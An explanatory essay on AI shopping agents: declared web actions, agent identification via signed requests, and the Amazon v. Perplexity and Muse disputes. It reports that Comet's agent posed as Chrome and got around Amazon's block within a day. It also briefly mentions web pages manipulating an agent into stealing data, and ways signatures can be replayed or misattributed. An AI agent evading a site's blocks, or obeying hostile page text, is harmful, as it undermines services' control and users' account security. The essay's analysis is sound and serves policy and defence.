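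Schultze and colleagues also timed 11 tasks in three of these applications. VOIX took between 0.91 and 14.38 seconds. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, took between 4.43 and 229.52 seconds and failed one task. An agent running GPT-5-mini in BrowserGym, a research environment, failed two tasks and spent 21 minutes creating a week's fitness plan, which took VOIX 14 seconds. The comparison favours VOIX because the teams had written actions for these applications, but the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real advantage.

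On phones and computers, apps can declare actions to the operating system. With Android's AppFunctions, a developer marks a function in the app's code, and Android indexes its description so that an assistant with the right permission can find and call the function. With Apple's App Intents, a developer defines an action with a title, typed inputs and a method that performs it, and Siri or the Shortcuts app can run it. In both cases the declaration is part of the installed app, so an app store can inspect it before release. A website, by contrast, can register different actions for each visitor and change them at any time.

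| Interface | Where the action runs | What the user can watch | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP | In the open page | The page, if its code updates it | Origin trial in Chrome |
| MCP server | Usually on the service's server | Whatever the agent's program displays | In general use |
| VOIX | In the open page | The page, and a panel listing the actions | Research prototype |
| AppFunctions | In the Android app | Possibly nothing, as the app can stay in the background | Part of Android since version 16 in 2025; developer library still in alpha in early 2026 |
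| App Intents | In the Apple app | Possibly nothing, as the app can stay in the background | Generally available since 2022 |

### Keeping the page and the declaration in agreement

The user judges the purchase by the page, while the agent relies on the declaration and the results of its calls. The page and the declaration can stop matching if developers neglect to update one of them, as with the outdated delivery charge described earlier. Schultze and colleagues see a particular risk of this in large, old codebases. If the declaration lacks a newly required field, such as a delivery day, the agent's call may fail, or the server may fill in a day that nobody chose.

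The best protection is to have the button and the declared action run the same code. In the example above, both would call `shop.addToBasket`, so a change to the delivery charge would reach the user and the agent together. Chromium's developers hope that most declarations will be "thin wrappers" of this kind. The form-based version would go further, because the browser would take the fields from the form. One member of the architecture group had seen a demonstration in which an action's description contained limits that belonged in the form's minimum and maximum settings. The shop could also run an automated test that places the same order with the button and with the declared action, then compares the two baskets.

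A declaration can also go out of date during a single visit, for example when the user moves to another product or the filter sells out. The page should then withdraw or replace the action. Klepper and Beaufort describe add-ons for common web frameworks that tie each action to a part of the page, so the action disappears when that part does. The teams using VOIX took the same approach, and their project board offered the "create task" action only while the board was on the screen. An agent may also read the list before the page has finished registering its actions. From Chrome 160, the page can ask agents to wait for up to ten seconds.

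**Actions that people can't see.** WebMCP doesn't require a declared action to have a button. Google's overview suggests a diagnostic action that lets an agent apply fixes otherwise hidden in nested menus. This is convenient, but the architecture group worries that people and screen readers might be unable to reach some functions, and that sites might eventually stop working for anyone without an agent. Users may also have to ask the agent to find out which actions exist. The VOIX extension lists them in a side panel, and browsers could do the same.

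Keeping everything in the shared structure also has a drawback. A member of the architecture group noted that people already put text meant for agents into accessibility labels, which screen readers then read aloud. A separate place for agents' instructions could spare blind users that text, provided the ordinary labels stay accurate. A sensible rule for the shop would be to offer agents only actions that a user can also find, carry out and undo by herself.

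The user may change the basket while the agent is working on it. Page code runs one piece at a time, but she can still click while a function waits for the server. If she adds a filter while the agent is adding one, the basket may end up with two. One remedy is to give the basket a version number that increases with every change. The agent sends the number it last saw, and the server rejects the call if that number is out of date. Setting the quantity to one is also safer than adding one, because the agent can repeat the call without ordering more.

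WebMCP lets the user or the agent cancel a call in progress, but cancelling only stops the page's code from waiting for the server. If the server has already added the filter, it stays in the basket. The page therefore has to show the basket's actual contents after a cancellation.

**Different content for agents.** A shop can also deliberately give agents information that differs from its page. Since its code can detect when an agent has called, it could rank products differently, leave out a cheaper one, or describe a subscription as a discount. Leaving out large photographs and slogans is harmless, because an agent has little use for them and a shorter result costs the user less. But the product, the price, the delivery terms and the length of any commitment ought to match what the page shows, because the user would base her decision on them.

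A browser can check part of what a site declares. It can identify which site registered an action and reject duplicate names and malformed declarations. By default, it prevents embedded content from other sites, such as a payment company's card form, from registering actions. From Chrome 159, a page can declare the format of an action's results, which lets an agent detect a result with the wrong structure. A browser could also flag an action marked as read-only if it visibly changed the shopping basket.

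But the browser cannot check what happens on the shop's server. A request that looks like a search may also store data, and a correctly formatted price may be higher than the one other customers get. It also cannot verify that a description is truthful, which matters most when somebody has written it to manipulate the agent.

The agent can check the result itself by reading the page after the call. If the accessibility tree shows one filter, a total of €38 and no subscription, the page matches the result. This takes one more observation, while a mistake is still easy to correct, and would catch most problems caused by neglect. It won't catch a shop that gives the same false information in both places. An agent limited to what VOIX exposes could not do this check, because it never sees the rest of the page. That restriction protects private information on the page, but it also makes the agent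 dependent on the shop's summary.

### One large action or several small ones

The shop also has to decide how much each action does. It could declare a single "buy" action that finds the filter, orders it and pays, or a dozen small ones that match the buttons on the page. Schultze and colleagues found that developers learned the format quickly but had trouble deciding which actions were worth declaring. Some teams fell back on simple actions for creating, changing and deleting things.

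Large actions are more reliable when they fit the task, because the model makes fewer decisions. If an agent gets each call right 97% of the time and errors are independent, it completes two calls correctly 94% of the time and eight calls only 78%. Real agents can notice and repair some errors, so the gap may be smaller. But a large action works only for requests its developer foresaw, and the developer may not have foreseen delivery to a neighbour.

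Small actions cover more requests and are easier to keep in line with the page. According to Schultze and colleagues, they give an agent little performance gain over clicking. They also lengthen the list that the agent's model has to read before choosing an action. Developers on Shopify's storefronts declare actions of intermediate size, including searching the catalogue, showing a variant of a product, managing orders and searching the shop's policies. The tutorial in freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026) similarly separates searching for a product from adding it to the basket.

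A user's control over an agent depends less on the number of actions than on where one ends and the next begins. If a shop offers a single "buy" action, the user can't check her basket before she is charged, unless the shop's code stops to ask her. She could intervene anywhere if every click were a separate action, but most of those points don't matter.

For the water filter, three actions would probably be enough: one to search, one to set the basket's contents and one to place the order. The agent could use the first two freely, since searching changes nothing and the user can empty the basket. The order action would carry the consequential hint and require the basket's version number and the total the user saw, so the server would refuse the order if either had changed.

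## Identifying the agent, its operator and its user

A shop that offers declared actions can tell that software added the water filter to the basket, but not whose software it was. The question "who is this?" is ambiguous, because the answer could be the program, the company that runs it, the copy working on this purchase, or the user. One operator may offer several agents, and each agent may have thousands of copies running at once for different people.

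| Question | Answer for the water filter | What the shop could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software? | A certain version of a shopping agent | Trace a fault, such as a version that misreads the delivery form |
| Which operator? | The company that runs the agent | Admit or refuse its agents, limit their traffic, complain to it |
| Which running instance? | The copy that began this task at 10:04 | Tell an accidental repeat of the order from a second order |
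| Which user? | The holder of a certain account | Deliver the filter and charge for it |

The shop needs the user's account to complete the order, and her login supplies it. The shop doesn't need to check her passport, just as it doesn't when she shops by herself. The number identifying the agent's running instance can be random, and the shop can delete it after the return period. Before the agent logs in, while it is only comparing filters, the shop doesn't need to know anything about the user.

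The operator matters most when something goes wrong. In a poll of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports the poll and retells an example from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for many websites. In the example, a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. A store cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it dealt only with Ezra. A bank that notices one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Websites have the same problem with a popular agent, because its many users arrive through the same servers and look identical.

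### Text labels and network addresses

Every browser sends its name and version with each request, in a line of text called the User-Agent header. An agent can put its own name there, but anybody else can use that name too. Many agents don't name themselves, and Cloudflare notes that they often use Chrome's label. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives one reason: an agent built on Chrome's underlying software may need that label for pages to display properly. A rule like Amazon's, which requires agents to label themselves, therefore depends on the operator's honesty.

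An operator can also publish the network addresses that its agents use, and the shop can compare each request with the list. A matching address is stronger evidence than a label because an impostor cannot easily send and receive messages using someone else's address. But an operator that rents cloud servers may share addresses with other companies and lose them when the infrastructure changes. Buying a dedicated block is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous users. The method doesn't work at all for an agent on the user's laptop, which has the same address as everything else in her home.

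A separate password for each website would identify the agent more reliably, but the operator would have to arrange one with every site the agent might visit.

### How a signed request works

Digital signatures don't need any arrangement in advance. The operator keeps a private key, which can produce signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, specifies how to sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing, applies that standard to automated traffic and adds a way to find the right key. In Meunier and Major's September draft, it works as follows:

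1. The operator publishes its public key in a directory, normally at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The agent's software lists the parts of the request it will sign, adds a creation time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key, and signs them all. It sends the signature, the list and the web address of the directory along with the request.
3. The shop fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, picks the key with the matching fingerprint, and checks the signature against the request it received.

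For the order itself, the list of signed parts might look like this:

```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790000060;
    keyid="NFcWBst6DXG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The signature covers the type of request, the shop's domain, the page, a fingerprint of the order's contents and the address of the operator's directory. It expires after 60 seconds. If somebody changed the order from one filter to five in transit, the contents would no longer match the fingerprint and the check would fail.

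The draft requires an agent to sign only the directory's address and the shop's domain, not the page or the contents. Anyone who saw such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Encryption hides them from most outsiders, but not from the intermediaries that handle traffic for the shop. A dishonest intermediary could place orders in the operator's name, although it would still need the user's session to charge her account. Meunier and Major's August version called for a unique random number in every signature, so that shops could detect reuse. The September version leaves this to the underlying standard.

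A small shop would probably never check agents' signatures itself. Akamai, which sits between websites and their visitors, verifies signatures and lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent, according to its *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*. Google has begun signing some requests from its own agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, Google still advises websites to rely mainly on network addresses and text labels while signing is experimental.

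### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't identify the user or the running instance of the agent. If the operator signs for all its users with one key, the shop sees the same signer for the water filter order and for a stranger's order a minute later.

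The signature also does not guarantee that an operator will keep the same identity. A dishonest operator can abandon its domain, register another for a few euros and start again with a clean record. The draft accepts this limitation because the protocol is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

A shop can also misidentify the operator when it checks a signature. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on his own domain and visits the shop, which stores the key under the key's fingerprint alone. On his next visit, he gives the address of a well-known operator's directory. The shop finds his stored key, sees that the signature is valid and attributes the request to the well-known operator, which has no way to notice. The draft therefore requires shops to store each key with the address it came from.

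At a working group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland raised a related risk, recorded in the minutes as "Anyone can host anyone's public key on their own URL" (IETF, 2025). Copying a public key doesn't let the copier sign anything. The later draft also makes each signature cover the directory's address, so the copier can't relabel somebody else's signed request as their own.

Theft of the private key is more serious because the protocol has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only delete the public key from its directory and wait for websites to refresh their copies. In the draft's example directory, a copy stays valid for a day, so a website that had just refreshed its copy could keep accepting the thief's signatures for up to a day.

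Several signatures on one request don't grant authority. The August version gives the example of a user, Alice, whose agent signs a request and passes it to a browser on a remote server, which adds a second signature covering the first. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent or Alice authorised the browser to act for them. A separate mechanism names the agent in an access token, alongside the user who granted the authority.

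These omissions are deliberate. The group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, includes agents that act for end users but excludes authenticating those users. It also covers only websites intended for people, so if the shop runs an MCP server, that server falls outside the group's work.

The group started on 23 October 2025 and planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but on 1 September it had only just published a first draft of its own. Disagreement about the protocol's purpose may explain some of the delay. At the November meeting, three participants asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first. One suggested that existing certificates, exchanged when a connection opens, would serve the purpose at lower cost.

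### Identifiers for agents, and two national schemes

A shop learns very little from the domain name of an unfamiliar agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard file in which the signer states its identity, its purpose and how many requests websites should expect. This would help a shop distinguish a shopping agent from a search crawler. But the operator writes the file, so the stated purpose is only as reliable as the operator.

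In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others could look up, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact after an incident. They thought identifiers were most justified where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments. An identifier seems excessive for a payment as small as a €38 order, unless it costs almost nothing to issue. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, treated separate identities for agents as a longer-term question in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). It put more weight on having agents show that they are acting on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user.

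Governments have begun to plan identifiers too. In June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced that the country would be the first to create a personal identification code for AI agents. The Estonian government's *Prime Minister Michal* reports that he backed an advisory board's proposal to develop a system, not yet running, in which an agent can act for a person or company within defined limits, and in a way that others can verify and audit. Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity* goes further, answering the question of whether an agent is an identity with "In Estonia, the answer is now yes."

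The Estonian plan combines identity with authority, while the IETF group keeps them separate. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, it should be possible to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or acting within a financial limit. A €40 limit on the water filter would fit the plan well. A shop abroad would still need a way to check the agent's ID code and a reason to trust it.

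China's plans are broader and less clear. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that China's cyberspace, economic planning and industry regulators jointly issued guidelines for AI agents in May. Geopolitechs, which analyses Chinese technology policy, says the guidelines discuss research into registration platforms, digital identities and statements of capability for agents. This research agenda doesn't by itself require anyone to register.

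*China Releases First National Standards for AI Agent Interoperability and Identity*, a page on an anonymous website, describes a national standard, GB/Z185-2026, with unique identity codes for agents. It reports that over 2,000 codes have already been issued, but an anonymous page is weak evidence for that number. If the designation is correct, the prefix GB/Z means the standard is guidance that Chinese companies don't have to follow.

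### The costs of being recognised

Websites could use an agent's identity to track its user. To prevent this, the August version of Meunier and Major's draft forbids signing keys tied to a particular person and says that a key should represent something like a company or a role. The rule works well for an operator with a million users, whose signature doesn't single anyone out, but if someone runs her own agent on her own domain, the key identifies her wherever the agent goes. The draft's example of a remote browser is hard to reconcile with the rule, because Alice's agent signs from a domain with her name in it.

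Websites also have reasons to want more information about the user than a shared key provides. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data, such as an account number. The bank could use this ID to block one of Ezra's clients and keep serving the rest.

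How much privacy users lose depends on how the operator computes the code. If it gives every website the same code for the same user, a shop and a health clinic could compare their records on that user. A different code for each website would prevent this and still let each one block an abuser. The operator should also include a secret when computing the code, because otherwise anyone could hash a long list of email addresses and look for matches.

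Critics also argue that identification favours large operators. Agent Community, an advocacy site, points out that an operator must apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic to appear on the company's list of trusted agents. Cloudflare removes the operator if its traffic drops off. In its defence, Web Bot Auth itself requires only a domain and a pair of keys, which a student can obtain. But a valid signature from an unknown domain gives a shop no particular reason to let the agent in, so in practice access depends on the lists. The IETF group has promised guidance on how its work affects the openness of the web.

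Agents may also have to identify themselves in practice, even if no rule requires it. Cloudflare plans to offer readable names that show merchants which account an agent acts for, and Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* reports that agents can choose whether to use them. But merchants will be able to require them, and Cloudflare expects unidentified agents to "prove themselves more". By contrast, Meunier and Major's August version states that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated, human or trying to evade anything.

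A shop that recognises an agent can also treat it worse. It could block an agent run by a competing retailer, or show higher prices to the customers of an agent that never compares offers. But websites already discriminate against agents they don't recognise. IETF slides on reCAPTCHA, Google's system for detecting bots, describe agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems associate automation with abuse. The slides argue that agents will need special treatment to succeed. An honest operator may therefore prefer to have its agent recognised, at some risk of discrimination, rather than have it face puzzles it can't pass.

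None of these schemes handles an agent that runs in the user's own browser well. It sends Chrome's label and the user's cookie from her home IP address, so the shop sees an ordinary visit. The operator can't include its private key in the software, because anyone who installed the agent could extract the key and sign as the operator. A separate key for each installation would identify the user's computer to every website. Signing each request on the operator's server would avoid both problems, but the operator would learn which sites she visits.

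The shop may not need to recognise this agent. Cloudflare argues that websites should care less about whether a visitor is a bot or a person and more about what the visitor does, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". An order for a single filter, placed at normal speed from an account with a long history, gives the shop little reason to worry. The shop has more reason to worry if the user later denies having placed the order and nothing in its records shows that software was involved.

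### Showing that a person stands behind an agent

Some websites need to know only that a visitor is legitimate, not who it is. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to show this without revealing the visitor's identity. An organisation called an anchor first checks the agent's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and gives the operator a signed endorsement. When the agent visits a new website, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the agent holds an endorsement from that anchor and has not already used it on that website within a set period. The website then issues a credential that allows a certain number of requests.

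To detect repeated use, the agent also sends a code derived from its endorsement, the website's domain and the current period. The code stays the same if the agent returns to the same website during that period, so the agent can't collect several credentials from one endorsement. Another website gets a different code, so the two websites can't link the agent's visits by comparing codes. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the protocol they build on does not yet seem to include the website's identity in this code. This omission could stop an agent from using one endorsement at many sites.

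The same techniques can show that the agent acts for a real person. The anchor would check that someone is human and has not enrolled before, and her agent would prove that it holds such an endorsement without revealing who she is. On 5 November, Cloudflare launched a wider initiative, Trusted Agent Delegation, in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). It proposes graduated levels of identification, so that not every user has to disclose her identity. Cloudflare presented the initiative with Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, which enrols people by scanning their irises. The two companies are still forming a working group, and Rijo notes that they have not named the coalition's members.

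Suppose the shop offers each new customer one filter at half price. A fraudster could open 500 accounts and have an agent order from each. If every agent had to prove that it acted for a different person, the fraudster would need 500 people, or at least their credentials. The shop could enforce the limit without collecting identity documents.

But people can sell, lend or lose their credentials, and a proof that somebody is human does not show that she asked for a filter. It also doesn't show how many agents she is running, so websites would still have to limit requests. If agents are anonymous, a website can't keep a list of banned ones or audit what a particular agent did. Rescorla and Barnes accept this in order to make it harder to discriminate between agents, and warn that attacks such as trying out stolen passwords become harder to detect. Their draft has not yet had a significant security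 analysis.

The anonymity can also fail. A website may recognise a visitor by her network address or browser details, regardless of what the cryptography hides. A website that acts as its own anchor could secretly give each user a different key and identify her by it. If few people use a particular anchor, knowing that someone uses it reveals a lot about her. People who can't or don't want to have their irises scanned would need another way to prove they are human, or their agents would be shut out.

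In the ordinary water-filter order, the user has logged in, paid and given a delivery address, so an anonymous proof adds almost no privacy at the checkout. It would protect her more on sites where she has no account, for example if her agent reads about a medical condition on a website that admits only agents acting for a person.

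## Deciding which agents to admit

A shop that knows whose agent is visiting still has to decide whether to admit it. The user may object to a refusal, since she chose the agent and the account is hers. On a phone, the maker of the operating system can also block the agent, because it controls which programs may operate other apps. The best-known attempt to settle the matter is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop.

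### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity's dispute began before Perplexity released Comet. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, says that by November 2024 Perplexity was ordering goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents off Amazon until the two companies had agreed on terms. In 2025 it released Comet, whose agent, the Assistant, works inside the customer's own account. Amazon noticed the Assistant in early August and asked Perplexity to label it. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the Assistant. According to the letter, a new version of Comet got around the block within 24 hours.

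Amazon wanted the label in the User-Agent header, where Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity had an obvious reason not to change the header, since the label would have let Amazon block the Assistant, as the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* observes.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but a company can also sue under it. Under the provision Amazon used, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out while the case went on.

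Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, after indicating at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on a 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it caused promotional messages to be sent within Facebook. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held Power liable even though its users had agreed.

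Chesney's order also required Perplexity to destroy any Amazon data it had collected through Comet, as Search Engine Journal reported. But she delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court then put the order on hold, so the ban seems never to have taken effect.

On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside. They based their decision on the meaning of "access". The Supreme Court had already held that accessing a computer means entering it or part of it, such as a folder or database. The panel therefore asked who enters Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops.

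For the technical answer, the panel relied on a brief by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others. The browser on the customer's machine requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the panel considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." It concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

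Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers choose each step, and that Perplexity had described the Assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. The panel did not fully accept either account. It noted that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed access and mostly discussed authorization, and that the Assistant does more than the browser extension in another Facebook case, which only recorded what its users saw.

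Perplexity also benefited from the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's reading of the law could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because it rested partly on statements that the Assistant "may not" choose the best price or delivery method.

The panel's explanation of how the computers connect is convincing, but its treatment of control is less so. Perplexity's servers choose every click, so the company surely has some part in what happens in the user's account. The judges seem to have recognised this, since they left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers.

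On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) quotes Amazon's description of the Assistant as "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

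### What the ruling did not decide

The court decided that Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under two statutes, on the evidence available early in the case. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, and that claims based on contract, copyright or tort (the law of civil wrongs) may still succeed. Some readers therefore went too far when they took the decision for a general right to bring an agent. Rijo (2026), for example, says in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

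The court also did not require Amazon to admit the Assistant. Amazon may still block it by technical means, if it can recognise it, and set rules for its customers. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote that preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, and asks what this means for customers. If the customer is the one accessing the site, she is presumably also the one breaking its terms when she sends an agent. The reasoning that protects Perplexity could therefore expose her to a claim or, more realistically, to losing her account.

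The outcome may also depend on where the agent runs. The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer. If an operator ran the browser on its own server, the operator's machine would request Amazon's pages, and much of the panel's technical reasoning would no longer apply. It would be even harder to describe Perplexity's earlier practice of ordering through accounts it managed itself as access by the customer.

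This gives operators a legal reason to put the agent in the user's own browser. If courts follow the ruling, they may end up encouraging this design, which makes agents hardest to identify.

### Amazon's block of Muse

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can fill in forms, send emails and shop. Within about a week it was the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon asked to be removed from the service. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September.

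This time Amazon addressed its customers directly. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that people who sent Muse to Amazon saw pop-ups warning that access by an unauthorised agent breaks the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The warning relies on Amazon's contract with its customers, which the August ruling had left intact.

Amazon complained that Meta had not asked permission, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also objected that Muse could open account pages and order histories when a customer told it to.

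Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, but doing so does not get them admitted. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that Amazon prohibits other companies' automated shopping tools in general. If Muse had identified itself properly, it would probably have met the same pop-ups sooner. Such a rule gives operators little reason to comply, because agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block.

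When Meta launched Muse, it said that any password a person shares goes into secure storage, so that Muse can use it without seeing it, and that Muse asks before taking sensitive actions. A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends online. Muse can pay with a card number generated for a single purchase.

These statements answer only part of Amazon's complaint. Hiding a password from the model prevents a hostile web page from tricking the model into revealing it, but the password is still stored somewhere. If it is stored on Meta's servers, a break-in at Meta could expose Amazon accounts, and Amazon would have no way to check how well Meta protects the passwords. Meta also says that Muse runs in a secure virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If Meta hosts that machine, the reasoning that helped Perplexity may not help Meta.

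Amazon's spokesperson defended the demand for permission by comparing agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said businesses normally opt in to. The comparison has some force, since a restaurant has to cook the orders an app sends. But Amazon's own service, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' websites. Amazon says the service identifies itself and that brands can opt out. If Meta offered the same terms, it would still not meet Amazon's demand that it stay away unless Amazon has agreed.

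In late September, Amazon said it was talking with Meta but declined to comment on possible legal action. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon loses little by blocking agents for now, because people mostly use them to research products and still do the buying themselves. The Business Times notes that if people start buying through agents, the agents may choose other shops.

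### When the operating system holds the list

On a phone, an agent may be unable to use an app even if the app's developer would welcome it. Google's Gemini assistant can operate Android apps on a virtual screen, but only those on a list that Google keeps. If a small shop's app is not on the list, the shop and its customers may have no way to let Gemini place orders through it.

A list is useful because Google can test each app before letting the agent use it, and can leave out banking apps until the agent makes fewer mistakes. Android's rule that several parties must consent also gives an app's developer a say in what happens inside the app. But Google decides which apps are on its list, and it has commercial relationships with many of the companies that would like to be included.

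To do what Gemini does on Android, a rival assistant needs deep access to the system, such as the ability to see and operate other apps, and Google controls that access. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this requires for the features that Gemini relies on, which it planned to finish within six months.

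The law lets Google take measures to protect the integrity of the system, as long as they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Most of the argument will probably be over which measures meet that condition. An agent that can operate every app on a phone could do great damage, so a phone maker has good reason to vet it, but much less reason to exempt its own agent from the same tests. A published standard that Gemini also had to meet would address most of the security concern without letting Google choose its competitors.

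No requirement the Commission places on Google would oblige a shop's app to serve a rival agent. On an Android phone, the agent needs Android to give it access to the screen and the shop not to turn it away. On a website visited from a laptop, it usually needs only the shop's permission, which is one reason agents spread faster in browsers than on phones.

### Whether the user or the service should decide

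One argument for letting people choose their own agent is that they already choose their own browser, and websites mostly accept it. An agent that compares prices can also save its user money. In a post criticising the March injunction, EFF gives the example of someone who asks Comet to find and order the cheapest 24-pack of toilet paper. If Amazon could keep out every agent but its own, customers would have to rely on Amazon for comparisons, even though it would rather they bought from Amazon. People who can't easily use a website themselves, including some blind people, would also lose a tool they depend on.

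A platform's power to refuse agents also affects the wider public. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed together. Journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, often by asking volunteers for access to their accounts. If using a tool after a platform had refused it violated hacking law, the platform could also stop people from investigating it.

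Still, a user can give permission only for what she controls. She can let an agent read her order history, but she can't commit the shop to putting up with the agent's mistakes. A service might therefore have reasons to refuse an agent that a user has authorized, and some of those reasons are better than others.

**Security.** Amazon's letter cites reports that web pages could manipulate Comet into stealing data or asking for bank details. According to the letter, Perplexity's terms also claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. This is Amazon's best argument, because the shop may have to deal with the stolen account. It supports refusing an agent with a known flaw until the operator fixes it, but not excluding all agents except Amazon's, unless Amazon can show that its own are better protected.

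Thieves use software to test stolen passwords they have bought, and a shop may be unable to tell an unlabelled agent from that software. If operators identify themselves, the shop can at least separate known agents from unknown software, but operators will only do this if the shop lets known agents in. A shop that wants honest labels therefore has to offer something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or higher limits.

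An agent that checks a price every minute for a million users could overwhelm a small shop's website. The shop can deal with this directly by limiting the number of requests, whether they come from people or agents. An agent buying one water filter views a few dozen pages at most, so load is a poor reason to refuse it.

**Advertising income.** The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon's letter doesn't mention advertising, but Amazon does have advertising income at stake. Lost advertising income is a weak reason for a shop to refuse agents, because the shop still earns its margin on the sale and nobody has to look at advertisements to buy something. A news site that depends on advertising has a stronger reason, because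 an agent that summarises an article for the user may leave the site with the cost of serving the page and no income.

**The customer relationship.** Amazon says that it has spent billions on a shopping experience that helps people find suitable products, and that Comet bypasses it. For example, Comet doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery that is already on its way, which can save time and packaging. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that agents often got prices and other data wrong. Customers may well blame the shop for such errors. But customers can judge whether their agent shops badly and stop using it, while they can't easily tell whether the shop's own assistant is steering them towards more profitable products.

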